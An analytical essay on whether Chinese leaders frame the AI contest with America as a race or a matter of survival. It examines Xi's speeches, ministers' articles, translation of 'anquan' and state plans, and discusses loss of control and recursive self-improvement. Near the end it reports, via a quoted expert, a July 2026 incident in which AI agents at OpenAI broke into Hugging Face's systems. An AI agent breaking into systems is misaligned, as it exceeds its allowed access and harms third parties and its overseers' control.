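# How Chinese leaders present the AI contest with America as vital, and what that means for AI safety

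## Background: who sets Chinese AI policy and how to read its texts

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2017, China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its leaders have since described AI as a technology that will help decide the country's place in the world. They also warn that people must keep control of it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about the technology's dangers. It is harder to establish whether that worry makes Chinese ministries and companies careless. Much of the evidence is in official texts, which Party officials write largely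 for other Party officials, and foreign readers who take them at face value will often misjudge them.

### Who decides

China's ministries answer both to the State Council, the cabinet, and to the Chinese Communist Party, through Party committees inside each ministry and Party commissions above it. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 map of the AI bureaucracy, places the real political power with the Party.

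Xi Jinping leads both the Party, as general secretary, and the state, as president. He intervened personally in the crackdown on private tutoring and tied himself to the zero-COVID lockdowns, but Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign of similar involvement in the AI regulations. State media did not credit him with directing them, and many provisions could be traced to think tanks and academics. On this account, Xi sets the direction, nobody contradicts him, and other people work out the details. Since the paper appeared in July 2023, Xi has devoted a second Politburo session to AI and given a keynote speech on it in Shanghai, so he may be more involved now.

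The Politburo, about two dozen of the Party's most senior officials, holds a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one policy topic, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, explains the format in the translator's notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The top leadership uses these sessions to show officials what it wants them to attend to, though the sessions don't make law. Two of them have been on AI.

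The State Council, now led by Premier Li Qiang, issues the large development programmes, including the 2017 AI plan and AI Plus, the August 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. The Ministry of Science and Technology implemented the 2017 plan, which mobilised other ministries, research institutes, local governments and private companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The broader five-year plans set priorities for the whole economy. Xi counts them among the Party's key methods of governing, according to the consultancy SinoInsider's *Qiushi article highlights Xi’s control over medium- and long-term planning* (2025).

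Binding rules come from lower-level bodies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Sheehan instead describes it as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Either way, its main job is controlling online content, and for years it tested AI models mainly for forbidden political output. The CAC and the bodies under it have turned to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents only in about the last two years.

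Three other ministries shape domestic AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads AI Plus, and after ChatGPT appeared the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across government. Nobody announced that role, and Sheehan could not tell how well it works. The science ministry advises the leadership on where the technology is heading, and the industry ministry handles factories and technical standards.

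The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. It also has ties to a think tank whose researchers publish on national security, so its views appear in print more often than its own announcements would suggest. The foreign ministry runs AI diplomacy through its arms control department. Sheehan has observed that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power at home. A conciliatory statement from the foreign ministry is therefore weak evidence of what the CAC will require of Chinese companies.

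The State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The Politburo held AI study sessions on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. The State Council published AI Plus on 26 August 2025, five days after completing the text, according to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The fifteenth five-year plan followed in March 2026. Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that another meeting was expected in Miami in December.

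### How a slogan travels

Chinese officials govern partly through *tifa*, fixed phrases that carry a political judgement and that officials repeat word for word. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how leaders argue over a phrase in internal channels, announce it once they have at least the appearance of agreement, and then expect subordinates to repeat it in public as a show of loyalty. If subordinates repeat it late or not at all, an outsider may suspect a dispute. Counting how often a word appears in one speech, as foreign commentators often do, reveals very little by comparison.

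AI Plus shows how policy passes from the top leadership to the ministries. At the April 2025 session Xi called for AI work "strongly oriented toward applications", and four months later the State Council issued its programme. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration wrote a version for the power and fuel industries, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). A manufacturing version, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a target of 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". By December 2026 the industry ministry had claimed that more than 30 per cent of large industrial firms used AI, as the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa reported in *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The ministry was assessing its own work, and some of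 those firms would have bought the tools anyway.

Slogans about risk also turn into paperwork for companies. Xi said in 2018 that China must make AI "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". The CAC's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms requires developers to enter their algorithms in a state registry and complete a "security self-assessment", and Sheehan found companies that had made more than five filings for a single app. Xi's phrase probably did more to help this regulation along than to cause it, because the Party had begun looking for ways to rein in algorithmic news feeds in 2017, after a backlash against the apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

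Phrases can also move from lower-level documents into top leaders' statements. In September 2021 an expert committee attached to the science ministry wrote that people should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The document was soft law from one ministry and did not commit the leadership to anything. Two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained nearly the same words. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he used them again in Shanghai in July 2026. Li Qiang made the same point at an internet conference that November, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

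"Coordinating development and security" is the Party's phrase for pursuing growth and guarding against threats together. Wang points out that many *tifa* resolve a conflict between two goals by insisting that the Party pursue both. This one leaves the trade-off open, so people interpret it to suit themselves. According to the summary in *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, reads the phrase's place in the new five-year plan as a correction to officials who put growth first. Chinese policy advisers who want faster AI development quote another old Party line: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

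### What weight a text carries

A readout is a summary of a meeting, paraphrased and published by an official outlet, usually the state news agency Xinhua. The April 2025 readout consists largely of paragraphs in which Xi "stressed" or "pointed out" something, with no transcript to check them against. Officials choose the words carefully, so analysts compare each readout with earlier texts. The newsletter AI Safety in China did this for April 2025 and found that the government had never before spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and had seldom been so specific about mechanisms such as early warning and emergency response. Analysts can tell from such a comparison that the wording changed, but not why. After a meeting with a foreign leader, each government also writes its own account and decides what to leave out.

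A signed article publicly commits a named official to a detailed position. The most authoritative place for one is *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theoretical journal, which the Central Committee and the Central Party School control. *Original Source*, a guide to the journal from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists pieces by Xi, provincial leaders and ministers, including the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin. A minister's article is good evidence of how that ministry sees its own field. Xi's articles carry the most authority, but their publication dates can mislead because many are old speeches. His June 2025 piece on planning combined remarks from October 2015 to April 2025, and a speech he gave in December 2021 was published the following May. When the journal prints an old text, the news may be that the editors chose to print it now.

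Scholars' comments are not policy, but newspapers print them right beside official language. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), for example, alternates between Xi's remarks from the Xinhua readout, which are policy, and the opinions of a Fudan University dean and a think-tank fellow. Still, academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan thinks senior scientists have more say in Chinese policy than their American counterparts do, while company executives have less. After a major Party document appears, affiliated experts also write primers on its changes of wording, which even many Chinese communists struggle to catch, as Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* notes. So a scholar's article may be an early draft of policy, an explanation of policy already made, or one professor's view.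 The author's rank and institution help to tell which, though not always.

### Safety, security and other terms

The hardest word in these texts is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". CSET translators distinguish the two in English as protection from accidental harm and protection from deliberate harm. Chinese does not force the choice. Take Xi's sentence 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控:

- "Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable."
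- "Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable."

The first version suggests engineers checking that a system will not do something disastrous, while the second suggests chips whose supply no foreign government can cut off, servers that hackers cannot enter, and chatbots that do not criticise the Party. Translators use both. CSET chose "safety" for Xi's words of April 2025, while Xinhua used "secure and controllable" in its English report from Shanghai.

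Whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security" has to be judged from context, and the answer varies between documents. Sheehan found that older uses of Xi's phrase stressed national security and sovereign control. CSET's translation of a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has "safety" in its title, but the standard deals mostly with content the Party objects to. Controlling such content is part of what Chinese officials call political security, the protection of Communist Party rule and the socialist system. But in July 2024 the Party leadership called for AI *anquan* oversight in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, which suggests it had large-scale physical danger in mind. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also found growing concern in a standards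 roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worry is mainly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and what may come after them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. One feared path from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Chinese as well as Western researchers have raised this concern. Gao Wen, a Peking University dean who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

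An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies already published. Chinese officials usually call such models "open source". Export controls are US restrictions, in place since 2022, on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department added limits on remote access to certain chips and servers. Beijing has responded to the controls with a policy of self-reliance, which means building chips, software and models at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off supply.

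### Three claims that run together

Foreign commentary on China and AI often conflates three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that AI matters greatly. The second, race framing, is that China is in a contest between countries that one side wins and the other loses. The third, survival framing, is that falling behind in AI would endanger the nation, the Party's rule, or both. A government can believe AI matters greatly without thinking of it as a race. Electricity mattered greatly too, but one country could have it without depriving another. A government can also race hard for markets and prestige without believing that its survival is at stake.

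In the April 2025 readout, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and spoke of the need to "win superiority" in it. Those phrases convey importance and, on a fair reading, competition, but not survival. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University grants that "no major power wants to fall behind" but treats talk of "winning the AI race" as Washington's language. The line about failing to develop comes closest to survival framing. But it is a long-standing Party phrase about development in general and mentions neither AI nor the United States, so it does not prove that Beijing sees an existential AI contest with the United States.

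AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that China has no coherent, state-led account of transformative AI. If that is right, a Chinese leader who calls AI strategic may have factory robots and hospital software in mind, and an American reader could mistake his statement for a bid for superintelligence.

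## What leaders say: speeches and signed articles

Xi has given three main speeches on AI, two to the Politburo (in October 2018 and April 2025) and one to foreign guests in Shanghai (in July 2026). He has also mentioned AI in speeches to officials about other subjects. In 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published two signed articles that deal with AI, and Yu Xiaohui, who runs a state research academy, published one.

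These leaders give different reasons for caring about AI: China might miss a technological revolution, it might lose to a rival, the Party's hold on power might weaken, or the technology might endanger people everywhere. The differences matter because these reasons favor different policies. Fear of missing a revolution will lead officials to hurry factories and hospitals into using AI, while fear of a system that nobody can control gives them a reason to slow down.

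### Xi to the Politburo, 2018 and 2025

On 31 October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that faster AI development was a "strategic issue", because it would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological and industrial revolution. The Chinese wording, 事关我国能否抓住新一轮科技革命和产业变革机遇的战略问题, became a fixed phrase, and Yu repeated it in full more than seven years later. Xi also compared AI to the lead goose (头雁) of a flock and called it an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, according to *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), an English version of the official readout by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. He already wanted self-reliance four years before the United States restricted chip sales, saying that the core technologies should be "firmly grasped in our own hands".

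Most of the 2018 readout covers Xi's remarks on industrial upgrading, schools, hospitals, care for elderly and disabled people, city management and policing. Near the end he briefly addressed risk, asking officials to study the legal and ethical problems and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". A Politburo member listening would have understood AI as an economic opportunity that also involved an international contest.

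Foreign accounts focused on the contest. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, counts the session among the first times China's top leaders openly treated AI as a lever of national power, which is a fair reading of the "handhold" line. The South China Morning Post (SCMP) went further at the time, reporting that Xi wanted China to develop, control and use AI "to secure the country's future". That phrase was the newspaper's summary and does not appear in the readout, but a reader with only the English report could easily have taken it for Xi's own view of the stakes.

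By April 2025 Xi was blunter about China's weaknesses. He told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, so that China would have an AI system under its own control (自主可控). He didn't name the United States, but its export controls are the obvious reason for the emphasis on chips. He also said more about danger than he had in 2018, calling both the opportunity and the risk "unprecedented", though he didn't say what the risk was.

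The best-known phrase from that session, 赢得优势, reads very differently in different translations. In CSET's version, Xi wants to "win superiority" in AI. Cao (2025), *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, a report for the state-run China Daily, uses "first-mover advantage" and "competitive edge" instead. Neither is a mistranslation, since 优势 is also the everyday word for an advantage, but CSET's wording suggests an arms race while China Daily's suggests a business plan.

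Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, describes the study sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry as well as to the bureaucracy. A leader trying to rouse companies and ministries will naturally emphasize what they could win. The phrase "win superiority" is therefore better evidence of what Xi wanted them to do than of how frightened he was.

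### January 2026 and "epoch-making"

On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its senior officials. He called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to an SCMP report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

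*Qiushi* printed the speech on 30 April without that phrase or those comparisons. In the printed text, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026), Xi gave AI a single sentence, as an example of the changes that officials should watch. His next example was China's shrinking population. He said AI was creating new ways of producing, living, studying and working, and had also brought "latent dangers" (潜在隐患). The state broadcaster CCTV's account from the day of the speech, *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), has him mentioning a new technological revolution at this point, but not AI by name.

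Xi may have said "epoch-making" and the editors may have cut it, or the newspaper may have taken it from another document. The phrase is weak evidence without a Chinese original to compare it with. It would add little even if it were genuine, because calling a technology epoch-making implies that a country would not want to miss it, and Xi had been saying that since 2018.

Two other passages in the printed speech are more useful. In one, Xi warned officials against rushing in together and following fashion as they developed "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth through advanced technology. Tom's Hardware linked this warning to duplicated investment and idle data centres. Xi was talking about wasteful local governments, so the warning is weak evidence of how fast he wants the leading AI companies to move. Still, if he thought the nation's survival depended on speed,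 he would probably have chosen a different warning.

In one sentence of the other passage, he demanded "fighting spirit" (斗争精神) against foreign "suppression and containment", economic problems and bad conduct inside the Party. He said officials who fail to "draw the sword" (亮剑) at critical moments must not get important posts. Party leaders use this vocabulary for almost everything, which is important context for foreign readers when a Chinese minister describes AI as a battlefield.

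Ten days later Xi chaired a Politburo session on "industries of the future". The English report, CGTN's *Xi Jinping urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), is about gaining a competitive edge and seizing the initiative. In the speech itself, which *Qiushi* later published as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) also told the Politburo to prepare for "technology slipping out of control" (技术失控), ethical lapses and the abuse of data. The warning covered future industries in general, not only AI, but he gave it to the Party's most senior officials almost six months before he said something similar to foreigners.

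### The security minister's two articles

Chen Yixin's first article appeared in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2026, the date of China's annual National Security Education Day. It is about how to coordinate development and security, and Chen turns to AI after a long survey of foreign dangers. Chen (2026) wrote that competition over technology between great powers had entered its most intense period of "close-quarters combat", and that high technology was becoming the "frontline and main battlefield" of international competition. These quotations come from a translation for the newsletter Sinocism by Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and a human translator might have chosen less vivid wording.

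Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), a note by a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, lists six categories of threat in Chen's article: foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Chen himself lists six "struggles", the last of which is against blockade (反封锁). The technology contest probably belongs under that last struggle, which would mean that Chen worries at least as much about foreigners cutting China off as about foreigners inventing something first.

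Chen cited the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. He wrote that armed forces there had used AI to combine intelligence, identify targets and support commanders' decisions, and that this had shown how much AI could change warfare "and even" human civilisation. Trivium concluded that the war was making Beijing more impatient for military AI and for technology of its own. The phrase "close-quarters combat" is therefore partly Party cliché and partly a description of what Chen had just seen in that war.

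The second article came out on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the internet regulator, the CAC, manages. Chen writes that countries now compete over technology chiefly in AI, and that the great powers have made AI a new field for their "strategic rivalry" (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by David Cowhig, 2026). He then summarises Xi's teaching on AI under eight headings, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline requirement. Much of this is quotation, and the lines about leapfrog development and seizing the initiative go back to Xi's 2018 speech.

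Chen added a detailed account of how AI could hurt the Party. Abuse of AI by adversaries could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", he wrote, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to invent political rumours and set people against each other. Cowhig explains that AI makes this worse than older propaganda because a network of machines can produce varied, persuasive, human-seeming talk cheaply enough for an enemy to do it on an industrial scale.

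Chen also feared that foreign spies could use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information, and that attackers could use it to find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. He also feared that countries with a lead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" industry standards and keep their systems closed. Bloomberg judged that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

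The main danger Chen describes comes from other people's AI, which matters a lot for AI safety. This view gives Beijing strong reasons to police what chatbots say, distrust foreign models and repair its networks. It gives Beijing much less reason to hold back its own developers, because the Party will want powerful AI if hostile governments are going to use it against the Party.

### Yu Xiaohui on catching up

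Yu Xiaohui is president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. He isn't a national leader, but in May 2026 *Qiushi* published his article explaining the state of the AI competition to Party readers. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), Yu (2026) wrote that spreading AI through the economy was necessary for "winning strategic initiative" (赢得战略主动) and for the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation.

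He seemed relaxed about China being behind in the technology, even though his statement sounds like a claim about national destiny. He reported from his academy's monitoring that the leading models are now replaced in weeks rather than months. Chinese companies, he said, can often catch up or take the lead on key technologies within one or two of these cycles. He added that spending more on larger models brings diminishing returns, which makes efficiency more valuable, and he cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a clever team can match the best models at low cost.

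If Yu is right, a country that falls behind can recover, perhaps within months. Presenting the contest as a matter of survival usually means assuming the opposite, that whoever gets ahead stays ahead for good. Some American researchers assume this about recursive self-improvement. Yu runs a state academy and would be unlikely to tell *Qiushi*'s readers that China was losing, which is a reason to discount his optimism. Still, the Party's main journal chose to print the optimistic version.

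He also admitted that an AI agent app nicknamed "Crayfish", which became popular at the beginning of the year, had exposed unclear limits on what agents may do, leaks of sensitive information and openings for attackers. He said it had made people more anxious about losing their jobs.

### Xi in Shanghai, and what foreigners hear

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had attended in person (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, Deutsche Welle). The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were there, as was UN Secretary-General António Guterres. DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* presented the event as Beijing's chance to offer the world an alternative to Washington's model of AI development.

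*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026; official bilingual text) contains Xi's strongest language on safety. He said that AI must remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and that governments should keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Immediately after the passage on human control, he asked other countries to join China in opposing the "overstretching" of national security (泛化国家安全) in AI and any country that puts its own security above that of others. He said AI development should be a symphony, not one country's solo. He also wanted to spare poorer countries a new "historical injustice".

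The complaint about "overstretching" is aimed at American restrictions on technology, and it is an old one, as Ng and Chan (2026) noted in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* for the Associated Press. It is in tension with what Chinese officials are told at home. In January Xi had told them to apply the "holistic" approach to national security, and Chen's version in April included terrorism, trade, energy and culture. Beijing would probably answer that a broad idea of security is harmless until a government uses it to keep technology from others. Developing countries, which Xi was courting, may find that persuasive. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the AP that the speech presented China as a reliable partner for them, and that China would not let America have a monopoly on the technology.

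The official English version of the speech also differs slightly from the Chinese. Xi said in Chinese that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重), but the English says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the balance between the two goals. The translators rendered Xi's formula 安全、可靠、可控 as "safe, secure and controllable", which covers both meanings of *anquan* (安全) but leaves out "reliable" (可靠).

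Chinese texts show that Xi also raises AI risk with the Politburo, which suggests that Chinese leaders don't talk about it mainly to impress foreigners. He used nearly identical words to call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025 and January 2026, and when he spoke in Shanghai. The April 2025 readout also mentions help for poorer countries.

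In Shanghai he dropped the competitive language he had used in Beijing, saying nothing about winning superiority or keeping core technologies in Chinese hands. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang similarly avoided such language on 13 October 2026, when he met foreign executives and scholars including Tim Cook, chairman of the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school. In Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), Ding calls AI a key force in a new technological revolution, which is the standard domestic line, but then speaks of benefiting "all humanity" where a domestic speech would have turned to competition. He also invited his guests to support the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body that China sponsors.

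The domestic speeches are publicly available in Chinese, but DigiChina observed in 2018 that official media gave considerably less detail in English. Foreigners who rely on the English reports will hear more about cooperation than Chinese officials do.

### Sorting the stakes

| Speaker, audience and date | Missing a technological revolution | Losing to a rival | Danger to Party rule | Danger to humanity |
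|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, Politburo, October 2018 | "seize the opportunities" | "gain the initiative" | no | no |
| Xi, Politburo, April 2025 | "seize this critical moment" | "win superiority" | no | "unprecedented risks", unspecified |
| Xi, provincial and ministerial leaders, January 2026 | new ways of producing and living | foreign "containment", not tied to AI | no | "latent dangers", unspecified |
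| Chen, Party readers of *Qiushi*, April 2026 | a new technological revolution | "close-quarters combat" | subversion, not tied to AI | effect on "human civilization", mainly through war |
| Yu, Party readers of *Qiushi*, May 2026 | the 2018 formula, repeated | "winning strategic initiative" | no | no; he lists security flaws and job losses |
| Xi, foreign guests, July 2026 | "rare, historic opportunity" | only as a complaint about others | no | "loss of control" |
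| Chen, readers of the internet regulator's magazine, September 2026 | seizing opportunities in new sectors | "strategic rivalry among major powers" | "directly threaten" political security | AI-made weapons, as a threat to China |

The only fear that every speaker shares is of missing out on a revolution. It is also the fear that has the least to do with the United States specifically. China could address it by putting adequate AI into its factories, schools and hospitals, even if American companies kept the most capable models.

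Rivalry is nearly as common in the domestic texts, and the language sharpened between 2018 and 2026, from gaining the initiative to fighting at close quarters. This is partly because the speakers differ, and a security minister will stress threats more than a president giving a speech on growth. The external situation had also changed, since by 2026 Washington had been restricting China's access to chips for more than three years.

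Only Chen, in September, ties AI directly to the Party's hold on power. One article by one minister is normally weak evidence, but he heads the ministry responsible for the subject, and his fear fits how the CAC has long regulated online content.

The leaders' newest and vaguest wording is about danger to humanity. In Shanghai, Xi named loss of control but did not describe what would follow from it. He has not warned in these speeches of a catastrophe like the one Gao Wen, the lecturer at the 2018 session, has warned of in print. Xi may share Gao's fear but think it unwise to say so, or he may mean something much more ordinary, such as a faulty system shutting down a power grid. Engineers would guard against those two dangers in very different ways.

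### Does anyone say "survival"?

Xi does not say in any of these speeches that China's survival depends on AI. The closest wording is in Chen's April article, where he writes that whether officials can properly coordinate development and security "is related to the rise and fall of the ..." (关系国家兴衰). That line is in a general passage, well before he discusses AI. Yu connects AI with national rejuvenation, which means making the country great again and presupposes that it will survive.

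Party leaders sometimes describe a problem as a threat to survival. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, told the Party congress in 2012 that a failure to deal with corruption could destroy the Party and the state (亡党亡国). Xi has had several chances to say something similar about AI and has not done so. Because officials in Beijing choose their phrases carefully, this is some evidence that he does not see AI as a matter of survival, though it is not conclusive.

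The best argument for still reading the speeches as being about survival comes from history. Chinese children learn the saying 落后就要挨打, "the backward get beaten". In the official account, the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution, and Britain's better-armed fleet then defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Foreign invasions and unequal treaties followed, in a "century of humiliation" that ended when the Party took power in 1949. Xi used the saying in a 2015 speech about Party schools, where he also said that the poor go hungry and that people who cannot make themselves heard get scolded.

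He did not use it in either Politburo readout on AI, in the printed Party School speech or in Shanghai, but he has alluded to the story more mildly on related subjects. In January 2026 he credited the five-year plans with helping to lift China from a "poor and weak" (积贫积弱) farming country to the world's second-largest economy. Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, opened by telling scientists that they were meeting at a critical period for national rejuvenation (民族复兴). Talk of seizing the opportunities of a technological revolution is a platitude from an American politician, but a Chinese official hears it knowing that, in the Party's account, China was the last country to miss such a revolution and lost much of its independence as a result.

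So the phrase carries more fear in Chinese than in English, but the fear is of missing the revolution altogether, not of coming second. Qing China barely took part in building steam engines. China would not be repeating that mistake if it used AI throughout its economy, even if its best models trailed America's by several months. The history explains why Chinese leaders want AI everywhere, but it does much less to explain why they would need to reach superintelligence first, if they want that at all.

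The starkest statements of the contest come from outside China. Nothing by Xi in these texts is as plain as Trump's September 2026 post, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*.

### What they say in private

Chinese leaders may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders have almost no way to check. One of the few reports on their private views comes from the Los Angeles Times, which asked the Trump administration about Chen's September article. An unnamed US official said the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks.

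This is slight evidence that Chen was not simply performing. The newspaper did not say how the official knew. Trump's advisers were divided at the time over whether to negotiate with China about AI, and anyone who favoured talks had a reason to describe Beijing as worried. It is also unclear which worry the official was confirming. The Los Angeles Times summarised Chen as warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control, which suggests AI escaping human control. In the lines Bloomberg quoted, the threat to the Party comes from human adversaries who abuse AI.

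Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing really is growing more concerned about loss of control. He said it had been closely watching American accidents, such as a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. He noted that the subject now comes up often in official speeches and documents, and Xi's remarks in January and July 2026 support his view.

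Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepted that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he thought it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want to negotiate a solution, particularly while it believed it was behind. Around the same time, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering". If Remler is right, Chinese leaders could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still choose to handle the problem on their own while trying to catch up.

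## What the state plans and pays for

China's published plans spread money across chip plants, robots, power stations and local start-ups, and the government's best-known AI targets concern how widely people use the technology. If Chinese leaders had decided that the nation's survival depended on building superintelligence before the United States, they would probably put the country's scarce computing power into a few laboratories instead and make hospitals and car factories wait.

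### AI Plus and its two percentages

Under AI Plus, the State Council wants the penetration of smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian retelling of a *Foreign Policy* article, notes that it is not entirely clear what the measure covers. It could be the share of people who use such products, the share of companies that do, or the share of new devices with AI built in. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get a long way towards 70 per cent just through people replacing their old phones.

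Foreign summaries can overstate the target. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a briefing for the news site Axios, describes it as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy" by 2030, a far more ambitious goal. A farmer who asks a chatbot about the weather might count towards the official target without having integrated AI into agriculture.

The programme's name recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 plan. The *Foreign Policy* article takes this as a hint that Beijing sees AI, much like the internet, as something to build into the rest of the economy to raise productivity, cope with an ageing population and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. Beijing hopes for large gains from using AI to analyse factory and logistics data, and small specialised models well short of the frontier can do some of that work. Neither percentage measures how capable China's models are or how they compare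 with America's.

Officials can also claim to have met a vague target when little has changed. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025), an article in The Washington Quarterly, describes a system in which politicians and executives get ahead by aligning themselves with Xi's agenda. A mayor in that system has an incentive to count old software as AI. Officials could likewise meet the manufacturing plan's target for "benchmark enterprises" by picking firms that were already advanced.

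### The five-year plan and the money

The fifteenth five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in it, about five times as many as in the previous plan. The increase is weak evidence, since ChatGPT came out between the two plans and almost any government would write more about AI now. The plan's full chapter on computing power is stronger evidence, because somebody has to pay for data centres. But we can't tell from the chapter what the data centres are for, since the same one can run scheduling software for a port or train a frontier model.

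Liu (2026) describes the plan as the blueprint for a push towards "absolute technological sovereignty" in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, an opinion piece in Fortune. Liu also reports that Xi told a national science conference that the financial system should "invest in hard technology", such as chips and robots rather than shopping apps. In the same passage, Xi asked investors to back small projects, start early and be patient. This advice suits growing an industry over decades. A government that expected the AI contest to be decided within two or three years would more likely tell its banks to back the few biggest laboratories.

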